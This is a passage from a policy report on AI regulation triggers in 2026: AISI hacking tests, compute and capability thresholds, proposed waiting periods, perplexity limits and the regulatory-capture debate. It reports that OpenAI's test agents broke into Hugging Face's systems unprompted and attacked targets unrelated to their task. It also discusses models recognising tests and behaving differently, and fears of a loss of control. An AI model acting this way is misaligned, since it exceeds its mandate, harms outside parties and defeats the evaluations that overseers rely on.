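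Most of these steps were requests, so they depend on thousands of organisations doing work that many had put off for years. Replacing an old system usually takes longer than the five months between Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

### How much warning the tests gave

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that the hacking ability of its later models might reach "High", the level below Critical. It reported that its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% to 76% in three months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. GPT-6 Astra came out about nine months later with a Critical rating.

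The speed of this rise was much harder to foresee, as it had been for the forecasters whose predictions for Cybench in 2025 were too low. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, much as METR does for software tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which would nearly triple it in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would increase the length almost sixfold in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

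By that point the tasks were too easy to show how far ahead the new models were. Only six took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare them with older ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. A fixed limit is useful for measuring a trend, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do with the same model and more tokens.

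AISI raised its forecasts throughout the year but still underestimated progress, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would beat Zero Energy. The public learned that this prediction was wrong on 1 December, more than two months after GPT-6 Astra's release.

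The NCSC's forecast from May 2025 has proved more accurate. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that the agency expected AI to increase the number and impact of attacks up to 2027, mainly by improving existing methods. The attacks of autumn 2026 fit that description well. The forecast was easier to get right because it concerned how attackers would use AI and gave no date for any particular ability.

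Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to start the next version of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network. Starting outside will show whether the models can get in unaided. AISI would also have to put a competent security team on the network to learn whether it could stop them.

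## Laws and company rules that respond to AI progress

The UK's advice on AI hacking came after AI models had become better at it, and most organisations were free to ignore the advice. A binding rule needs a trigger, a measurable event that makes new duties apply, and lawmakers have to choose it before they know which ability will improve sharply next. They have mostly chosen the amount of computing used to train a model, while AI companies use tests of dangerous abilities. In 2026, people inside those companies also began to ask for limits on the pace of development.

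### What changes in two years

A major law often takes two years or more to pass and apply. In that time, a quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(24/d):

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, trend from 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| Training compute of the largest runs | 5.2 months | 5-fold | 25-fold |
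| Length of hacking tasks, AISI's February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 6-fold | 34-fold |
| Time horizon, METR's recent trend | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 100-fold |

Suppose a legislature takes two years to pass and bring into effect a law that applies once AI can do tasks ten times as long as it can today. Reaching that threshold takes 3.3 doublings in task length, which is 23 months at the older pace and 12 months at the recent one. At the recent pace, models would pass the threshold a year before the law takes effect.

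The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a month before the first reasoning models came out, but the European Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the month before the Commission gained that power, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a European business association that called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence". California took only about a year to pass and apply its law, SB 53, though its governor had vetoed an earlier bill in 2024.

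In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The arithmetic supports his point that AI advances faster than institutions respond. It doesn't show that danger grows at the same rate, because a model with a time horizon 100 times as long won't necessarily do 100 times as much harm.

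### Compute thresholds

Three rules have set a compute threshold, above which legal duties apply:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
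| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |

President Biden's order gave no reason for its training compute threshold. The threshold is about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, so the order probably covered no model that existed at the time and was aimed at the next generation. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

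The EU chose a number that GPT-4 had already passed. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the purpose was to capture the most advanced models, and the set of models that qualify may change over time. (The Commission also uses 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all, Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains. GPT-3 would have passed that, and it brings much lighter duties.)

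A company has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the higher threshold or the company expects it to. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that this duty can arise before training starts, because companies reserve the chips well in advance. The company can argue that its model is an exception. Otherwise it must deal with risks of large-scale harm, which include cyber offence and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them to developers of the most advanced models.

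California's law uses the computing threshold from Biden's order and counts later fine-tuning towards it. Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Small firms that use a lot of computing are exempt from this requirement because of the revenue test.

Better algorithms weaken any fixed number. If a level of ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, developers will need fewer each year to reach it again. The table uses the two rates of algorithmic progress from the earlier forecasts:

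| Years from now | If efficiency triples each year | If it grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

By the third year, a developer could reach that level without crossing either threshold. Something similar has already happened with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which outscored GPT-4 but used too little compute to reach even the European threshold.

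Post-training can also make a model more capable without a larger training run. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, the model before it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model because competition left too little time to do so on a very large one. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one, though the estimate could be wrong by enough to change that.

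The EU has a separate test for companies that modify somebody else's model. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, such a company usually takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek needed about 18% more compute to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1, so another company could have made the same change and stayed well under the threshold.

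None of these thresholds includes the computing a model uses after training. A customer who lets an agent work for 15 hours, or gives it better tools, may get far more out of it than the developer's tests suggested, but the model's legal category stays the same.

A compute threshold has one advantage over any test of ability: a company can work out whether the rule applies before it spends money on training. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must test their models, though it is a poor way to tell which models are dangerous. The EU's lawmakers seem to have understood this. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces a passage of the Act under which the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and benchmarks should supplement it. The Commission can change the number without a new law, and can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such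 as the model's size, training data and number of users. In California, an agency reviews the definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of tested ability that triggers predefined safeguards once a model reaches it. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels for hacking work this way. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them while OpenAI is still developing it. The threshold applies regardless of how the developer achieved the ability.

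The developer usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish but lets them choose the thresholds. Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 that is separate from its own policy. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that companies can submit one framework for the law and use another in practice.

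Outside testers can reduce this problem if companies give them enough access. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He compared this to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. OpenAI then made a similar commitment. Zvi welcomes both commitments but finds that the companies have given less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

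The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would make outside checks compulsory. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit, according to the newsletter amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need continuing assessment by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". If Congress doesn't pass the bill before new members take their seats in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

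Saturation is a serious problem for any capability threshold, because once a model passes every test, the developer can no longer show that it is below the threshold. The developer can assume that the model has reached it, as OpenAI in effect did when it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. This errs on the side of safety, but a company under commercial pressure has a reason to treat the remaining doubt as reassurance that the model is below the threshold.

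The other option is to build a harder test. AISI spent five months building its hardened network, and the first Astra model beat it. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so that length would have about doubled during the work. For the new test to stay hard enough for a year after that, it would have to allow for 12-fold growth from the day work began.

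Models may also learn to recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects this to become more common as models improve. Thresholds that depend on test results would then become less reliable as models grow more capable, which is when those thresholds matter most.

### Limits on pace

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

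Amodei went further in September because, he said, AI was speeding up AI research and a group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task in the Hugging Face intrusion. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law whose most specific limit on speed is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. During that period, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The aim is to stop a loop in which each model builds the next before anyone has understood it.

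Such a wait delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers can go on using the previous model. If research runs at speed v₁ with the old model and v₂ with the new one, a wait of W days costs:

delay = W × (1 − v₁/v₂)

For a wait of 75 days, the delay is about 7 days if the new model makes research 10% faster, 25 days if it makes it 50% faster and 37 days if it doubles the speed. The rule's effect therefore starts small and grows with the size of the improvement, which is roughly what its supporters want. But the word "significantly" leaves a loophole, since a company could make several small upgrades instead of one large one.

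Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures model to estimate the effect of a 60- to 90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027. In the model, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges and depend on all the guesses in the model.

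Anthropic has begun a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if kept up, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Postponing the training would delay them by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

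Several critics think this is far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*) had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the US lead over China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

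Pachocki proposed a different kind of limit in late 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* publishes the company's measurements of how well its models predict text before post-training. The measure, log-perplexity, is another name for the loss that scaling laws describe, and lower is better:

| Model | Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
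| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | Transformative hacking and mathematical ability |
| Model used on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options. A loss of 0.69 would be equivalent to a choice between two.

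Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity score that none of them will pass until they have met a stated goal, such as a better way to monitor what models are doing. The advantage is that developers can see the score change before they know which abilities will come with it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

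As Pachocki acknowledges, the measure leaves out a large source of progress. Training a model to reason makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit on perplexity would have missed the entire rise of reasoning models. OpenAI also took its measurements on its own private code, so no other company can repeat them, and results on different text aren't directly comparable. The number is valuable as a single company's record of its own pre-training, but a regulator couldn't yet enforce a rule based on it.

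### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of this in a September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the two companies lead the field and so can slow down whenever they like, but that they were instead asking for permission to form a cartel and for an approval process that would replace their liability for faulty products.

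The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that heavy rules would crush new companies, and it questions the independence of METR, Amodei's example of an outside evaluator. It reports that METR's funders include Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

The usual reply to Sacks is that slowing down alone would hurt a company too much. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but loses customers if it does so by itself. Sacks has a point that an agreement between two leaders is easier than one among ten. But such an agreement might break competition law and wouldn't bind anyone else. On AISI's tests, downloadable models matched the hacking ability of the best models within about four to seven months,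 so a slowdown by two companies might gain little more time than that.

In his November essay, Amodei answers Sacks directly on liability. He writes, in passages Zvi quotes, that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits and that states should remain free to set stricter rules. An industry trying to escape responsibility would ask for the opposite on both points.

The size limits also weaken the charge that leading AI companies would profit from strong regulation. In June Anthropic proposed rules only for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up would be exempt for years. Trump dismissed the September call on the grounds that strong regulation would bankrupt the leading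 companies, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that they would profit from it.

The worry is more persuasive when applied to the assessors. If only three firms qualify to assess models, as amuseonx imagines, and each appointment takes nine months, the wait can keep a competitor out of the market even though no rule forbids it from entering. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office check the supply and independence of assessors every year, which would detect a bottleneck but not remove it.

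Companies can want a rule both because they are worried and because it would help them, so arguing about their motives won't settle much. The wording of a bill is better evidence, because a lawmaker can check whom it exempts, who picks the assessors and whether it limits lawsuits.

### When to act

The disagreement about triggers is partly about how much evidence a government needs before acting, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma.

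People who favour acting early point out that evidence about a new ability arrives late. If a government waits for proof and then takes two years to legislate, the models it regulates will no longer resemble the ones that caused the harm. Some harms, such as an engineered epidemic, can't be undone. Bengio and colleagues made this case in 2023. But early rules may aim at the wrong thing. Europe and the United States both set their compute thresholds before the first reasoning models came out, and California reused the American number afterwards. Amodei now wants to slow down, but he thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

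Others would wait for demonstrated harm before legislating. A legislature then knows what it is trying to prevent, and is less likely to protect today's leading companies by accident. Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows that even an expert can be confidently wrong about AI's effects for ten years. Sacks argues that product liability already gives companies a strong reason to be careful, and that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. Liability works when the harm is limited and victims can trace it to a company able to pay. It is much less effective when a criminal has used a downloaded model, or when the damage would exceed the value of the company.

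A third group would put the effort into measures that help whether AI advances quickly or slowly, such as replacing old software, keeping backup systems and requiring companies to report incidents. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) supports building this resilience. So do Narayanan and Kapoor, even though their forecast is very different and they expect AI's effects to take decades. Reporting also shortens the delay at the centre of the dilemma, because regulators hear of an incident within days or weeks instead of months later. But resilience is slow and expensive to build, and it protects poorly against some dangers. For example, patched software in hospitals wouldn't help much if a company lost control of a model inside its own data centre.

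A government can combine these approaches by requiring testing and reporting now, funding better defences, and passing laws with stricter powers that stay unused until a stated event occurs. That event has to happen early enough for those powers to be useful.

### Which triggers would have caught the rise in hacking

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to take over one of AISI's test networks from start to finish. The table compares that date with the moment at which each trigger was met, whether or not a law was in force at the time:

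| Trigger | Met by | Compared with 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | GPT-4, March 2023 | 3 years earlier |
| 10²⁶ operations | Grok 4, July 2025, if not before | 9 months earlier |
| Anthropic's judgement of its own model | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Same time |
| US export controls | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, summer 2026 | 2 to 4 months later |
| A serious public incident | Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | 3 months later |
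| OpenAI's Critical level | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 5 months later |
| An official report of more real attacks | NCSC statement, November 2026 | 7 months later |

The compute thresholds gave by far the most notice but no information about hacking. Their value would have depended on the duties attached to them. The EU's duties, which include dealing with cyber offence, had applied for eight months when Mythos Preview appeared, but the Commission could not enforce them for another four months. Anthropic's decision to give the model only to selected partners matched the kind of staged access that guidance under the Act recommends, as Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* observes. But Anthropic made that decision after it had built the model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well on hacking tests.

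OpenAI's Critical level came late compared with Mythos Preview, but OpenAI applied it before releasing GPT-6 Astra. The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects downloadable models of that strength only in 2027, so defenders got a specific warning at least several months before attackers could have such a model without restrictions. That is enough time to fix exposed systems, but most laws take longer to pass.

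A perplexity limit of 0.8 would have stopped OpenAI just before these abilities emerged. But nobody could have known to choose 0.8. Zvi quotes Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Developers could still agree to stop and test at regular intervals, which doesn't require predicting what they will find.

A waiting period would have done little against hackers, because it restricts using a new model for AI research, not selling it. It might have delayed GPT-6 Astra by a few weeks. Waiting for demonstrated harm would have meant acting in July at the earliest, and a law that took two years to pass would not have been ready until mid-2028. Improving general resilience required no trigger, and according to the NCSC it would have prevented nearly all of that autumn's attacks.

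The fastest binding action used export controls, a power the US government already had. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply, Fortune (2026) reports, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged that its abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at AISI's hardened network, so officials acted well before the abilities that now worry them most appeared. A standing power to restrict models can work in weeks, but developers cannot predict when it will be used unless the agency publishes the tests and results that would lead it to act.
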